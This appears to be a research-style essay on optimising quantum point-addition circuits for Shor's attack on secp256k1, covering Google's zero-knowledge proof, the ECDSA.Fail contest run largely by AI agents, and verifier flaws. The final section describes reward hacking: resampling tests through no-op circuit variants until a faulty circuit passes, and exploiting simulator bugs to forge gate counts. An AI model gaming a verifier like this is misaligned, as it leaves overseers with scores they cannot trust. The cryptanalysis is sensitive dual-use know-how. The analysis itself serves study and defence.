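Shor's algorithm, which Peter Shor published in 1994, would solve this problem on a large enough quantum computer. A register of qubits can hold a superposition, a weighted combination of many numbers at once. The algorithm prepares a superposition of all pairs (u, v) and computes

f(u, v) = uG + vP = (u + kv)G.

The two forms are equal because P = kG. If u goes down by k and v goes up by 1, f stays the same, so its values repeat in a pattern that depends on k. Measuring the register at this point would only give a random pair, so the algorithm first applies a quantum Fourier transform. This makes the parts of the superposition interfere, so that a measurement probably returns numbers from which an ordinary computer can work out k.

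Most of the work is in computing f, which is a long series of point additions. Processing the bits of u and v one at a time would take 512 additions. Recent designs process 16 bits at a time and look up the right multiple of G or P in a precomputed table, which reduces the number to 32. The first addition can be replaced by a plain lookup, and extra processing on an ordinary computer makes the last three unnecessary. That leaves 28 additions, so any saving in the circuit for one is repeated 28 times.

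Two numbers describe the size of these circuits: the number of logical qubits, which act as the memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, which largely determines the running time. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, write that each logical qubit requires hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate acts on three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1.

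Quantum circuits need a gate like the Toffoli because their operations have to be reversible. An ordinary AND isn't reversible, since an output of 0 can come from three different inputs. A Toffoli gate keeps both inputs and flips a third bit if both are 1, so applying it again undoes it. But error-corrected quantum computers can only carry out this gate with specially prepared quantum states, which take a lot of hardware to produce.

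Reversibility also makes the modular inverse harder to compute. An ordinary computer runs Euclid's algorithm until it finishes, then discards the intermediate values. In a quantum circuit, the inputs in the superposition would finish at different times, so the circuit has to run for a fixed number of rounds. It also has to return its scratch qubits to zero without losing information, because any trace of the intermediate values would spoil the interference. The inverse takes little computation on an ordinary computer, but it uses more resources than any other part of a quantum point addition.

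### Google's estimates

Babbush and colleagues had two circuits for point addition, one designed to save qubits and the other to save gates. These are their upper limits for a single addition and for the whole attack:

| | Low-qubit version | Low-gate version |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits, one addition | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates, one addition | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
| Logical qubits, full attack | 1,200 | 1,450 |
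| Toffoli gates, full attack | 90 million | 70 million |

The full attack follows from the single addition by a short calculation. If T is the number of Toffoli gates in one addition and the table lookups cost 3 × 2^16 gates each time, then

total Toffoli gates = (T + 3 × 2^16) × 28.

This comes to about 64 million for the low-gate version and about 81 million for the low-qubit version. Each version also needs 16 more qubits to control the lookups. These figures are all within the published limits, so Google only had to prove the size of the point-addition circuits.

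Earlier designs had kept either the qubit count or the gate count low, but not both. One needed only 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, while another needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits. Google's circuits reduced the product of qubits and gates to roughly a tenth of that of the best earlier design for attacking a single key.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that a superconducting quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the version. Half the computation doesn't involve the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish 9 or 12 minutes after the key appeared. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, so an attacker might be able to redirect a payment before it went through. These times assume hardware that nobody has built.

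Google withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. Craig Gidney, a co-author, had found the improvement about a year before and meant to publish it. Gidney (2026) recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that other people questioned whether publishing was wise, and that the proof was a compromise.

### How the proof works

Google wanted to prove that it had a circuit that stayed within the stated limits and correctly added points on 9,024 test inputs. The proof has four parts.

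The first is a restriction on the circuits. Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum programs, so Google's teams of agents later had to prove their programs correct in Lean. Point addition is easier to test because any two points have one definite sum. Shor's algorithm applies point addition to a superposition of inputs, but a tester can try one input at a time.

Google limited its circuits to a set of operations called kickmix. Some of these turn one string of bits into another, as a Toffoli gate does. Others change only the phase, a quantity attached to each string that doesn't appear in the output but affects interference. The last kind clears a scratch qubit by measuring it. Running the computation backwards would also clear the qubit, but would roughly double the number of gates. Measuring uses fewer gates, though half the time it leaves a phase error that further gates have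 to correct. None of these operations spreads a single input over a huge number of strings, so an ordinary computer can simulate them.

The security company Trail of Bits, in *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), gives a toy circuit that adds 1 to a three-bit number:

```
CCX q0 q1 q2    flip q2 if q0 and q1 are both 1 (a Toffoli gate)
CX  q0 q1       flip q1 if q0 is 1
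X   q0          flip q0
```

If the input is 3, or 011 in binary with q0 on the right, the first line gives 111, the second 101 and the third 100, which is 4. A simulator can confirm this and count three qubits, three operations and one Toffoli gate. Google's circuits use the same kinds of instruction but contain up to 17 million of them.

The second part is the choice of test inputs. If Google had picked them, it could have designed a circuit that worked only on those, and the proof had to work without an outside examiner to choose them. So the program computes them from the circuit itself. A hash function turns the circuit's bytes into a long stream of random-looking numbers, which the program uses to generate the points, so changing any instruction in the circuit changes all the tests.

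A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have a chance of at most 0.99^9024, or about 1 in 2^130, of passing every test. The large number of tests guards against a cheat who keeps making harmless changes to a faulty circuit, each of which produces new tests, until one version passes. With only 1,000 tests, a circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would pass about once in 23,000 tries. A computer could easily make that many tries, but it could not make the 2^130 or so needed with 9,024 tests. An error rate of up to 1% is acceptable because it would make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

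The third part is the simulator. For each test, it sets the qubits to the input, applies the operations in order and compares the result with the correct sum. One wrong answer stops the program. The simulator also counts qubits, operations and Toffoli gates, and checks that they are within the limits. The Toffoli count is an average over the tests, because some gates run only after a particular measurement result.

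The first three parts make up an ordinary test that Google could have run in private. The fourth lets outsiders confirm that the test ran and that the circuit passed. Google ran the program inside SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This is a simulated processor that produces a proof of what it computed without revealing the private input.

Trail of Bits explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total. If someone runs it on 2 and 3, it produces 5 and a proof. Anyone can check that the program output 5, but they can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's secret input was a circuit. The public output was the limits the circuit had met and a hash of the circuit, which works as a fingerprint. If Google releases the circuit, anyone can check that it is the one in the proof.

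SP1 can prove this because each instruction changes the processor's state in a fixed way. A whole run becomes a long table in which each row must follow from the one before, and equations can express that requirement. SP1 splits the table into pieces of about four million instructions, proves each piece and combines the results into one proof. It then wraps that proof in a second kind, because the first kind doesn't fully hide the input. The wrapper relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge such a proof, as Babbush and colleagues point out.

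### Why the simulator had to be public

A zero-knowledge proof is always about a particular program. If Google had kept the program secret, readers would have learned only that some program had run on some input and reported success, which a program that accepted every circuit could also have done. To rely on the proof, readers must be able to check that the simulator tests point addition and counts gates properly, and that the proof belongs to that code. Google therefore published the source code with its instructions, and a verification key that ties the proof to the compiled program.

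The alternative was to let a few outside experts examine the circuits confidentially. But everyone else would then have had to trust those experts, and Babbush and colleagues wanted a proof that anybody could check. They were writing partly for cryptocurrency users, many of whom doubt warnings about quantum computers.

Publishing the code did help expose its faults. Trail of Bits found bugs that let it forge a proof, and it credits the discovery entirely to the well-documented simulator and instructions. Google then fixed the bugs.

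### What stayed secret

As long as the cryptography holds, a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the circuit beyond the statement it proves. However, that statement is informative, and so is the paper that presents it.

Babbush and colleagues acknowledge two such leaks. Readers could tell that Google performed point addition with a classical reversible circuit and handled several bits at a time by table lookup. The team considered both leaks harmless because recent designs all did the same. In *Google's Quantum Crypto Paper Tells You Quite a Lot*, the AI developer Ben Goertzel made a longer list that included the 16-bit windows, the 28 additions, the kickmix operations and the exact limits for each circuit. The list isn't fully reliable, because it includes a trick for sharing one modular inverse among several calculations, which Google's main estimates leave out. But Goertzel was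 right that the main secret was how the circuit carried out the addition internally.

The limits also narrowed down what that secret could be. Point addition works on two 256-bit coordinates, which take up 512 of the low-qubit circuit's 1,175 qubits and leave room for about 2.59 more 256-bit numbers. Trail of Bits noted that one well-known family of circuits for the modular inverse also needs an extra qubit for each of about 512 rounds, to keep the calculation reversible. Any design from that family would need a way round this requirement to match Google's figures. An outsider could therefore identify a specific problem to work on without learning anything from the proof.

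People also learned from the announcement that a circuit with both few qubits and few gates existed, which they might otherwise have been unsure of. Gidney compares this to the story of George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. A closer parallel is AlphaEvolve's experiment with Nikodym sets, where a hint about size alone improved the search. Gidney adds that announcing a secret attracts attention, which matters in a field as small as quantum computing.

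The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June 2026 Gidney reported that André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, had posted a preprint with circuits that needed similar numbers of qubits and gates to Google's. Long and colleagues report that one of them uses 1,192 logical qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. Goertzel had guessed that three to five specialists would need six to twelve months to get within two or three times Google's gate counts.

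According to Gidney, Schrottenloher worked out the method from the Google team's earlier papers. The most resource-intensive step in point addition is a form of multiplication, and four months before the announcement the team had published a way to do it with less memory, in a paper on a different algorithm. Google's own papers contained the key ideas and the announcement gave people a reason to look for them, so the first rediscovery is not evidence that the verifier was dangerous.

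The rediscovery did not break the proof either, since nobody had extracted Google's circuit from it. A zero-knowledge proof can keep a particular circuit secret, but it can't stop people from finding another. Schrottenloher's construction differs in its details, but that makes little difference to an attacker. Stealing someone's bitcoin requires that person's exact private key, whereas any circuit will do if it is correct and within the resource limits.

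### From a limit to a score

Google's program gives a yes-or-no answer. Writing Q for the number of qubits and T for the average number of Toffoli gates, the low-qubit proof required

pass = all 9,024 sums correct, Q ≤ 1,175 and T ≤ 2,700,000,

as well as at most 17 million operations in total. On its own, this would be a poor guide for an optimisation loop, because a circuit with 1,176 qubits would fail in the same way as one with 5,000. But the simulator has to count the qubits and gates before it can compare them with the limits. The proof hides Google's exact counts by publishing only the limits. People testing their own circuits have no reason to hide the counts from themselves, so they can simply print them and compute

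score = Q × T if all the sums are correct, and infinity if they are not.

This has the same form as the score for sorting networks, and the change takes a few lines of code. Someone who could see only whether the test passed could still recover T by rerunning it with different limits. A binary search would find T to the nearest gate in about 22 runs.

A searcher can also leave out the virtual machine, which is the slow, compute-heavy part. It is used to convince other people without showing them the circuit, and a search loop needs only the simulator's result. *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* describes a toolkit called TrailMix that works this way. TrailMix runs the same simulator that Google compiled into its proof, but directly on an ordinary computer, and compares new circuits with both of Google's published limits.

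Long and colleagues chose to multiply Q by T because the product is easy to compute and roughly tracks how much quantum hardware the circuit would occupy and for how long. Google's proof doesn't require this. Halving the qubits lowers this score as much as halving the gates. The score leaves out some factors that would matter on a real machine, such as how many gates can run at once. Google's low-qubit circuit scores about 3.17 billion and its low-gate circuit about 2.99 billion.

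The result meets most of Wei's conditions for an easily verifiable task. Everyone agrees on the correct sum of two points. TrailMix's simulator runs 64 tests in parallel, and at that rate 9,024 tests take 141 passes through the circuit. For a circuit with 17 million operations, that is about 2.4 billion simple steps, which should take a modern processor seconds. Different computers can check different circuits at the same time. The result meets the low-noise condition least well, because a circuit with errors much rarer than 1% can pass and the product is only a rough measure of the hardware needed.

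Saving one qubit or a few hundred gates improves the score slightly, so an optimisation loop can build on small gains. The loop can improve the circuit that a quantum computer would use to find a private key, though it can't find the key itself by guessing.

It is harder to say how much Google's code added to what people could already do. The formulas for point addition are public, and a good programmer could have written a similar simulator. But Google supplied a ready-made test that its own circuits had passed, along with two target figures. This saved other people from designing a test and arguing over whether it was fair, which may have been more useful for a public contest than the code itself.

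In June 2026, Justin Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher, remarked in a post that the verifier makes an ideal reward function for AIs. People had already begun to use it in this way. The post prompted EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google’s Hidden Shor Optimization*. Drake was not a neutral observer, being a co-author of Google's paper and later of the ECDSA.Fail paper too.

The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports that the blockchain company Eigen Labs used Google's software to launch ECDSA.Fail on 30 May. Its evaluator, like Google's, derives 9,024 tests from each submitted circuit. It checks that the sums are correct, that every scratch qubit returns to zero and that no phase errors remain. The last two checks matter because a circuit could give the right sums and still ruin the interference that Shor's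 algorithm depends on. The starting circuit had 2,715 qubits and an average of 3,960,753 Toffoli gates, and the product of the two gave it a score of 10.75 billion. To beat Google's better circuit, participants had to cut the score by about 72%.

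## What did the public and its AI agents achieve with that verifier?

By 26 July 2026, participants in ECDSA.Fail and their AI agents had cut the score of the contest's starting circuit by 86%, to half the score of Google's better circuit. They have cut it further since. But agents took the idea behind much of that reduction from outside the contest, from Schrottenloher's reconstruction of Google's circuits, which appeared two days after the contest opened.

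### Record and replay

Two steps use about 90% of the Toffoli gates in the circuits from Schrottenloher (2026), *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. The first divides one 256-bit number by another, and the second multiplies two 256-bit numbers. Each step overwrites one of its inputs with the result. Earlier designs divided by computing a modular inverse, multiplying by it, and running the inversion backwards to clear the scratch qubits.

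Schrottenloher drew on an earlier Google paper, *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025), which has a more efficient method of division that never computes the inverse. To divide one number by another, the method runs Euclid's algorithm on the divisor, records the steps, and then replays them on the number to be divided.

The earlier toy point addition needed 3/4 modulo 17, which is 5. When the same division is done by record and replay, the recording starts from the pair (17, 4), the prime and the divisor, and the replay starts from (0, 3).

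| Step | Recording | Replay, modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (17, 4) | (0, 3) |
| Halve the second number | (17, 2) | (0, 10) |
| Halve | (17, 1) | (0, 5) |
| Swap, subtract the first from the second, halve | (1, 8) | (5, 6) |
| Halve | (1, 4) | (5, 3) |
| Halve | (1, 2) | (5, 10) |
| Halve | (1, 1) | (5, 5) |
| Subtract, halve | (1, 0) | (5, 0) |

Halving an odd number modulo 17 requires adding 17 first, so half of 3 is 10. During the recording, each step depends on the two current numbers. If the second number is even, the step halves it. If it is odd, the step subtracts the first number from it before halving, and swaps the two before subtracting if the first is larger. The replay applies the recorded steps in order without checking the numbers.

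The replay works because every step is linear, so multiplying both starting numbers by c also multiplies both final numbers by c. Modulo 17, the pair (17, 4) is the same as (0, 4), and the steps turn it into (1, 0). They therefore turn (0, 4c) into (c, 0). If 4c is 3, the replay produces c = 3/4. Undoing the steps in reverse order multiplies by 4 instead, so the same mechanism handles both of the resource-intensive operations, division and multiplication.

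A reversible circuit can't throw the divisor away, but it can keep the list in its place, because the list contains enough information to rebuild the divisor. As Euclid's numbers shrink, the list grows into the qubits they free. For 256-bit numbers, Schrottenloher's circuit runs about 400 steps. Each step has three possible forms, so three steps have 27 combinations, which fit in five qubits, and the whole list takes about 667 qubits. At its widest point, the circuit holds the list and two 256-bit numbers, which together take about 1,179 of the 1,192 qubits that the low-qubit version uses.

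Khattar and colleagues' method needed roughly as many qubits as Google's, but too many gates. Schrottenloher reduced the gate count in two main ways. The circuit compares two large numbers by their top 40 to 50 bits only, which very rarely gives the wrong answer. It also exploits the prime p used by secp256k1, which is so close to 2^256 that reducing a number modulo p mostly means adding a small constant. For a prime without this property, the same design needs about 3.6 million Toffoli gates instead of 2.4 million.

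The finished circuits use about 1.5% more qubits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates than the upper limits Google published. Google's actual counts could be lower than those limits, so these figures alone don't prove an improvement. But Gidney, who knows Google's secret circuits, confirmed that the Toffoli count was slightly better.

Schrottenloher was well placed to make the connection. As Ivezic (2026) notes in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, Schrottenloher had recently co-written a design for the same problem that used very few qubits but about a thousand times as many gates.

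### How the contest worked

Participants in ECDSA.Fail try to lower the score Q × T, where Q is the largest number of qubits the circuit uses at once. They copy the public code, change the circuit and run the verifier, which they may not alter. The site publishes the code and score of each submission accepted as an improvement, along with the participant's name and the AI model they say they used. Two side tracks, for the fewest qubits and the fewest gates, preserve designs that would not improve the main score.

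In about eight weeks, more than 100 participants produced over 400 accepted submissions. Long and colleagues collected the participants' prompts, scripts and logs. Some participants had research agents look for ideas and run experiments that needed little compute, and an engineering agent turn the promising ideas into clean code. Others used a coordinating agent that gave each worker one idea to try in its own copy of the code. Workers tried changes on small cases before running the full verifier. If a circuit failed, they checked whether the sums, the phases or the scratch qubits had gone wrong, and repaired the smallest faulty part.

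Participants also recorded which ideas had failed and why, so that later agents could avoid them, or try them again if the circuit had changed enough. Some had an agent watch the leaderboard and work out which change in the code had caused each improvement. Several kept their own branches going rather than always switching to the new leader, and took from others only what helped.

People mostly left the coding to agents. They chose which designs to pursue, supplied specialist knowledge and stepped in when a search stalled. Sometimes they told agents to rebuild a whole component and accept a worse score until the rebuild was finished. Karpathy's keep-or-revert loop would have discarded such work at the first step.

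At least one participant instead used the verifier to collect good pieces of circuit and trained a small model on them. The model's results levelled off, and neither a larger model nor reinforcement learning helped.

### How the score fell

The starting circuit used an older inversion method. Participants at first kept that method and cut the circuit from 2,715 qubits to 2,002 by packing the scratch space more tightly, recomputing some values instead of storing them. They then reached 1,168 qubits by switching to record and replay.

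One obstacle at that point was that the circuit kept the coordinates of the added point in qubits even when it wasn't using them. A rebuilt version, derived from Trail of Bits' TrailMix toolkit, loaded them only when needed. It also merged steps of Euclid's algorithm so that one step could halve a number twice, which cut the list to 261 steps. Each merged step could take five forms, which would normally need three qubits. But three steps had 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, and seven qubits can hold 128, so the circuit stored every three steps in seven qubits instead of nine. This shrank the list from 783 qubits to 609. By 26 July the best circuit had 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 Toffoli gates, for a score of 1.496 billion, down from 10.75 billion.

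The next large gain made the list longer. In ordinary record and replay, many steps compare two long numbers to decide whether to swap them. A reversible comparison has to examine many bits, and its answer then controls a swap of the full width and must itself be cleared afterwards. The new design, which Long and colleagues call ping-pong, avoids both. It keeps two odd numbers and changes them in turn, so no swap is necessary. If they leave the same remainder when divided by 4, the number whose turn it is becomes half their sum, and otherwise it becomes half the difference. Starting from 13 and 5, and changing the second number first, this gives

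(13, 5) → (13, 9) → (11, 9) → (11, −1) → (5, −1) → (5, −3) → (1, −3) → (1, −1).

Either choice produces an even number that isn't a multiple of 4, so half of it is odd and the process can continue. The circuit only has to check the lowest two bits of each number. It runs 704 rounds and stores one bit per round to record whether it took the sum or the difference. The ping-pong circuit has 15% more qubits (1,321) than the circuit it was based on but 26% fewer Toffoli gates (952,707), and it scores 1.259 billion. It was the first circuit with fewer than a million Toffoli gates.

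That record has also been beaten. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites the leading circuit on 12 November, which had 1,227 qubits and 722,917 gates, for a score of 0.887 billion.

Submissions that aimed for the fewest qubits used a different method. Their circuits keep the numbers of Euclid's algorithm and the coefficients of the inverse in two shared blocks of qubits, and move the boundary between them as the numbers shrink and the coefficients grow. By 26 July this had produced a circuit with 825 qubits, and a later submission needed only 813. The 825-qubit circuit, however, executes about 489 million Toffoli gates for a single addition, some 376 times as many as the best-scoring circuit of the same date. Going from 828 qubits to 825 added 41 million gates. Such a circuit might suit a machine that was very short of qubits but could run for a long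 time without an error.

### Comparing the circuits with Google's

These are the figures for a single point addition:

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, low-gate version (upper limits) | 1,425 | 2,100,000 | 2.99 billion |
| Open reconstruction, low-gate version | 1,446 | about 1,860,000 | 2.70 billion |
| Contest, start | 2,715 | 3,960,753 | 10.75 billion |
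| Contest, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1,299,453 | 1.50 billion |
| The same circuit, adapted for table lookups | 1,162 | 1,684,161 | 1.96 billion |
| Contest, ping-pong | 1,321 | 952,707 | 1.26 billion |
| Contest, leader on 12 November | 1,227 | 722,917 | 0.89 billion |
| Contest, fewest qubits on 26 July | 825 | 489,161,900 | 404 billion |

On these figures, the July record scores half as much as Google's low-gate circuit, and the November leader less than a third. The comparison is loose, though, because the contest's task is easier. The contest supplies one of the two points as ordinary, known data, whereas in the attack for which Babbush and colleagues estimated the resources, that point comes from a table lookup, so it is in superposition. Knowing the point allows shortcuts. For example, if a known bit decides whether to perform an addition, and the bit is 0, the circuit can skip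 the addition and its gates.

Long and colleagues measured how much this matters by adapting the July circuit to load the point from the table before each of the three stages that use it, and clear it afterwards. This added 11 qubits and about 30% more gates, but the product of the two counts is still 35% below Google's. The new counts include the lookups, which Google's limits for a single addition leave out, although Google's real counts may be somewhat below those limits. Either way, the circuit keeps most of its lead on the harder task, at least for a single addition. Long and colleagues have not assembled and tested the complete attack.

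The contest circuits also fail more often than Schrottenloher's, which made no errors on 10,000 random inputs. On 100,000 fresh inputs, the July circuit failed 0.192% of the time and the adapted one 0.191%. A circuit that fails this often can pass the contest's 9,024 tests only with a lucky set of inputs, which participants could search for. Over the 28 additions of a full attack, the chance of failure would be about 5%. An attacker could make up for that with a few extra runs, so the errors reduce the gain only slightly.

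*Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days* (Häner, Tripier and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by specialists, sets out a full attack for a trapped-ion quantum computer at the company IonQ. From the figures that Guang and colleagues give for it, each addition works out at about 2.0 billion, lookups included, which is close to the 1.96 billion of the adapted July circuit. The two aren't strictly comparable, since the IonQ count is the highest seen in 100 runs and the contest's is an average, and the IonQ team may have learned from the contest's public circuits. Still, the comparison suggests that the contest had reached the level of a strong professional team by July and had probably passed it by November.

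Guang and colleagues also used a contest circuit to divide the attack into many shorter runs, because a quantum computer has to stay free of errors only until a run ends. They proved that, within their resource limits, splitting the IonQ attack in advance could shrink its largest run by a factor of at most 1.86. With the point addition from the leaderboard, a standard way of splitting gave a factor of 2.81, and their improvements raised this to 3.87. Their best design needs 102 runs, each with 1,246 qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. Recovering one key takes more than a thousand additions, each of which can fail, so they added checks that discard suspect runs. The design then found the key in all 563 simulated trials on secp256k1. The simulations sampled each run's outcome using the mathematics of Shor's algorithm, since no existing machine could run the circuits. These trials are good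 evidence that the contest's circuits are useful outside the contest, even with their errors.

### Who contributed what

Long and colleagues went through the code of 400 accepted changes up to 18 July and sorted each by its main purpose.

| Main purpose of the change | Number |
|---|---|
| Removing redundant work | 244 |
| Reusing qubits or freeing them sooner | 50 |
| Clearing scratch qubits more cheaply | 22 |
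| Exploiting values known in advance | 19 |
| Replacing an operation with a cheaper one | 14 |
| Merging neighbouring operations | 12 |
| Processing several bits or steps at once | 8 |
| Storing the list of steps more compactly | 7 |
| Replacing an algorithm | 2 |
| Changing only the set of tests | 19 |
| No real change to the circuit | 3 |

Most of the 244 changes narrowed a comparison or a sum to the bits that seemed to affect the result. Agents are well suited to this work, which is tedious and requires many trials. But the table doesn't show how much each change saved, and a few structural changes saved far more than most of the small ones. It also leaves out 882 changes made before the contest, which introduced most of the techniques, and it ends before ping-pong. It therefore shows how participants refined the circuit once they had the main ideas, but little about where those ideas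 came from.

The method behind record and replay had been public since October 2025 in a paper by Khattar and colleagues, but Long and colleagues found no sign that any agent had applied it to elliptic curves independently. Submissions that used it appeared only after Schrottenloher's paper, and agents then implemented and improved it quickly. This is weak evidence about what agents can discover, because they had only two days before Schrottenloher's paper came out, few people had joined, and participants had not yet built good tools for searching the literature. Khattar and colleagues' paper was also about polynomials and error-correcting codes, so an agent looking for better point additions might never have opened it. The agents missed a connection that a specialist found, but they might have found it with more time.

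The low-qubit track followed a similar pattern. Its early circuits came from TrailMix, and implementing a method that Luo and colleagues, a Chinese research group, had published in 2026 cut the count from 947 qubits to 851. Participants and agents then reduced the count to 813, which is 22 fewer than in that group's own later design.

Schrottenloher's low-gate circuit has a product of about 2.70 billion, a quarter of the contest's starting score, so copying the published design could have cut the main score by a factor of four. The July record improved on that design by a further factor of 1.8, and by November the improvement had reached a factor of 3. These factors are approximate because the interfaces differ slightly, but they suggest that the contest's own work made a substantial difference, even though it began from someone else's design.

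Ping-pong is the best evidence that agents can help with structure as well as detail. It combines record and replay with an older way of finding common divisors that looks only at the lowest bits. Both techniques already existed, but the combination was new, and it changed how the circuit makes decisions instead of trimming the existing ones. Long and colleagues describe it as the product of a workflow in which an agent took part. They add that this doesn't mean the agent invented it alone, and the public record doesn't show who had which idea.

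Long and colleagues credit several of the key techniques and breakthroughs to six participants working with their agents. When progress stalled, the next advance often came from someone other than the person who made the last one, and sometimes from a newcomer. Because the code was public, everyone else could then build on it. This is a plausible advantage of an open contest over a single team, but nobody ran a closed version for comparison.

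The contest also had no comparison group working without agents. Participants chose their own tools, starting points and budgets, and the available models and circuits changed during the contest. The same people might have made most of the same progress with ordinary search programs and more time, or they might have given up after a week. Long and colleagues say the record isn't enough to tell which would have happened. Their caution is more credible because they include the contest's organisers and several of its leading participants, who had reason to present the contest favourably.

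The record of failures is incomplete as well. By the cutoff, the site had received 826 submissions. It accepted 412 and rejected 253, and the other 161 failed to run properly. People submitted only what they thought would pass, so the acceptance rate of about one in two overstates how often the search succeeded. The archive doesn't include most of the experiments that agents ran on participants' own machines, the branches they abandoned or the ideas they never submitted. Without those, nobody can work out how many attempts an improvement took or how much computing it used.

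## When does a better score not mean a better algorithm?

The contest's record circuit of July 2026 passed all 9,024 tests, yet it gives a wrong sum for about one input in 520. It got through within the rules, which let participants draw a new set of tests by making harmless changes to the circuit.

This is a mild case of a common problem. Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* that most measures people use to train and test AI systems stand in for something harder to measure, as passing a set of tests stands in for working code. This gap allows reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. In an optimisation loop, it can happen when the verifier has a bug, its tests cover too little, or an agent gains access to the scoring system.

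### A bug in the verifier

In April 2026, two weeks after Google published its proof, Trail of Bits published one that exploited two bugs in Google's simulator to appear better. The new proof passed Google's verification for a point-addition circuit with a reported 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually performs about 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice either of Google's limits, and no quantum computer could run it.

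One bug affected the gate counter. Each instruction in a circuit file has a number from 0 to 17 that identifies the type of operation. Google's program didn't check that the number was in this range, presumably because every extra check makes a zero-knowledge proof slower to produce. The compiled program looked the number up first in a table that led to the code for counting the gate, then in a second table that led to the code for performing it. If the number was too large, the first lookup read past the end of its table and into the second, so the simulator performed the gate without counting it.

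The other bug let a circuit erase information. The simulator didn't check that the three qubits of a Toffoli gate were different. If all three are the same qubit, the gate turns a 1 into a 0 and leaves a 0 unchanged. This resets the qubit, which no reversible operation can do. With this reset, Trail of Bits could build ordinary logic gates and clear scratch qubits in a single step, avoiding most of what makes quantum arithmetic difficult. Even so, its first working version used 1,288 qubits, and Trail of Bits had to find a more compact way of computing modular inverses to get below Google's 1,175.

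An optimisation loop might have found the resets by accident, by itself. A proposer that tried many small edits could easily name the same qubit twice, and the resets would have helped it lower the score. The counter trick is less likely to be found by accident because it depends on the layout of the compiled program, but an agent that could read that program might work it out.

The bugs did not affect Google's claims about its own circuits, but they were more serious because the circuits were secret. Anyone can inspect a public circuit and notice an instruction that makes no sense. Readers of a zero-knowledge proof see only the reported limits, and Trail of Bits could have forged any Toffoli count. It chose zero, which no expert would believe, but a count of 1.9 million would have looked like ordinary progress.

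Outsiders are in the same position with a circuit from WarpSpeed, an AI system built by the company doubleAI. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, a technology newsletter, doubleAI reports that the circuit uses 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, for a score of 1.20 billion. doubleAI has published a zero-knowledge proof but not the circuit. The score is plausible, since the contest's public circuits had beaten it by November.

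The company also says that its agents audited the contest's verifiers and found gaps that combined cryptography, performance engineering and software security. Quantum Zeitgeist doesn't describe the gaps, so it is unclear whether they could have let a false result onto the leaderboard. The newsletter quotes one check from the company's documentation, which is to run the circuit forwards and then backwards and confirm that every qubit returns to its original state. A check like this would have exposed Trail of Bits' resets, because a qubit reset from 1 to 0 doesn't return to 1 when the circuit is run backwards.

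### Tests that cover too little

The July record's errors are not due to bugs. The tests depend on a hash of the circuit, so any change to the file produces new tests, and the contest's code makes such changes easy. Long and colleagues explain that each circuit ends with 96 instructions that have no overall effect. They form 48 pairs, each of which flips one of two qubits and then flips it back. The choice of qubit in each pair gives 2^48 versions of the same circuit, each with its own tests, and a participant can try versions until one passes.

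A circuit that fails on a share ε of all inputs passes a random set of 9,024 with probability

(1 − ε)^9024,

so the average number of attempts is 1 divided by this. A full attack chains 28 additions, and the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is 1 − (1 − ε)^28.

| Error rate of one addition | Average attempts to pass | Chance of an error in 28 additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5 | 0.3% |
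| 0.1% | 8,300 | 2.8% |
| 0.192% (July record) | 34 million | 5.2% |
| 0.5% | 4 × 10^19 | 13% |
| 1% | 2 × 10^39 (more than 2^128) | 25% |

Searching 8,300 versions is trivial. Even searching 34 million is feasible, because each attempt can stop at the first wrong sum, which comes after about 520 inputs on average for the July record. Above an error rate of about 0.37%, a search would typically try all 2^48 versions without finding one that passes. The test therefore rules out an error rate of 1%, as Google intended, but it gives much weaker assurance about rates of a few tenths of a percent.

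About half of the accepted changes that Long and colleagues audited combined a new set of tests with a change to the circuit, in addition to the 19 that altered only the tests. Some of these new test sets allowed a slightly less accurate circuit to pass. Changing the tests can also lower the score directly, because the same circuit has a lower average Toffoli count on inputs that happen to trigger fewer of its conditional gates.

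Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the task is. Since Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors, trading accuracy for a smaller circuit is legitimate as long as the score includes the price, which the contest's score does not. If one wrong addition ruins a run, the expected work for a successful attack is roughly proportional to

Q × T / (1 − 28ε).

The correction adds less than 6% to the July record, but it can cancel out a small improvement. By doubleAI's count, the median improvement on the leaderboard in the month before its announcement was about 0.05%. A change of that size makes the algorithm worse overall if it adds even two wrong sums per 100,000 inputs, and 9,024 hand-picked tests can't detect that increase.

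Long and colleagues reran 42 of the accepted submissions on the same 50,000 random inputs. The large fall in the score remained, but some apparent improvements shrank or became losses when the researchers allowed for errors over a full attack. They treat this calculation as illustrative. It assumes that errors on ordinary inputs carry over to superpositions, and it leaves out phase errors and scratch qubits that the circuit did not clear.

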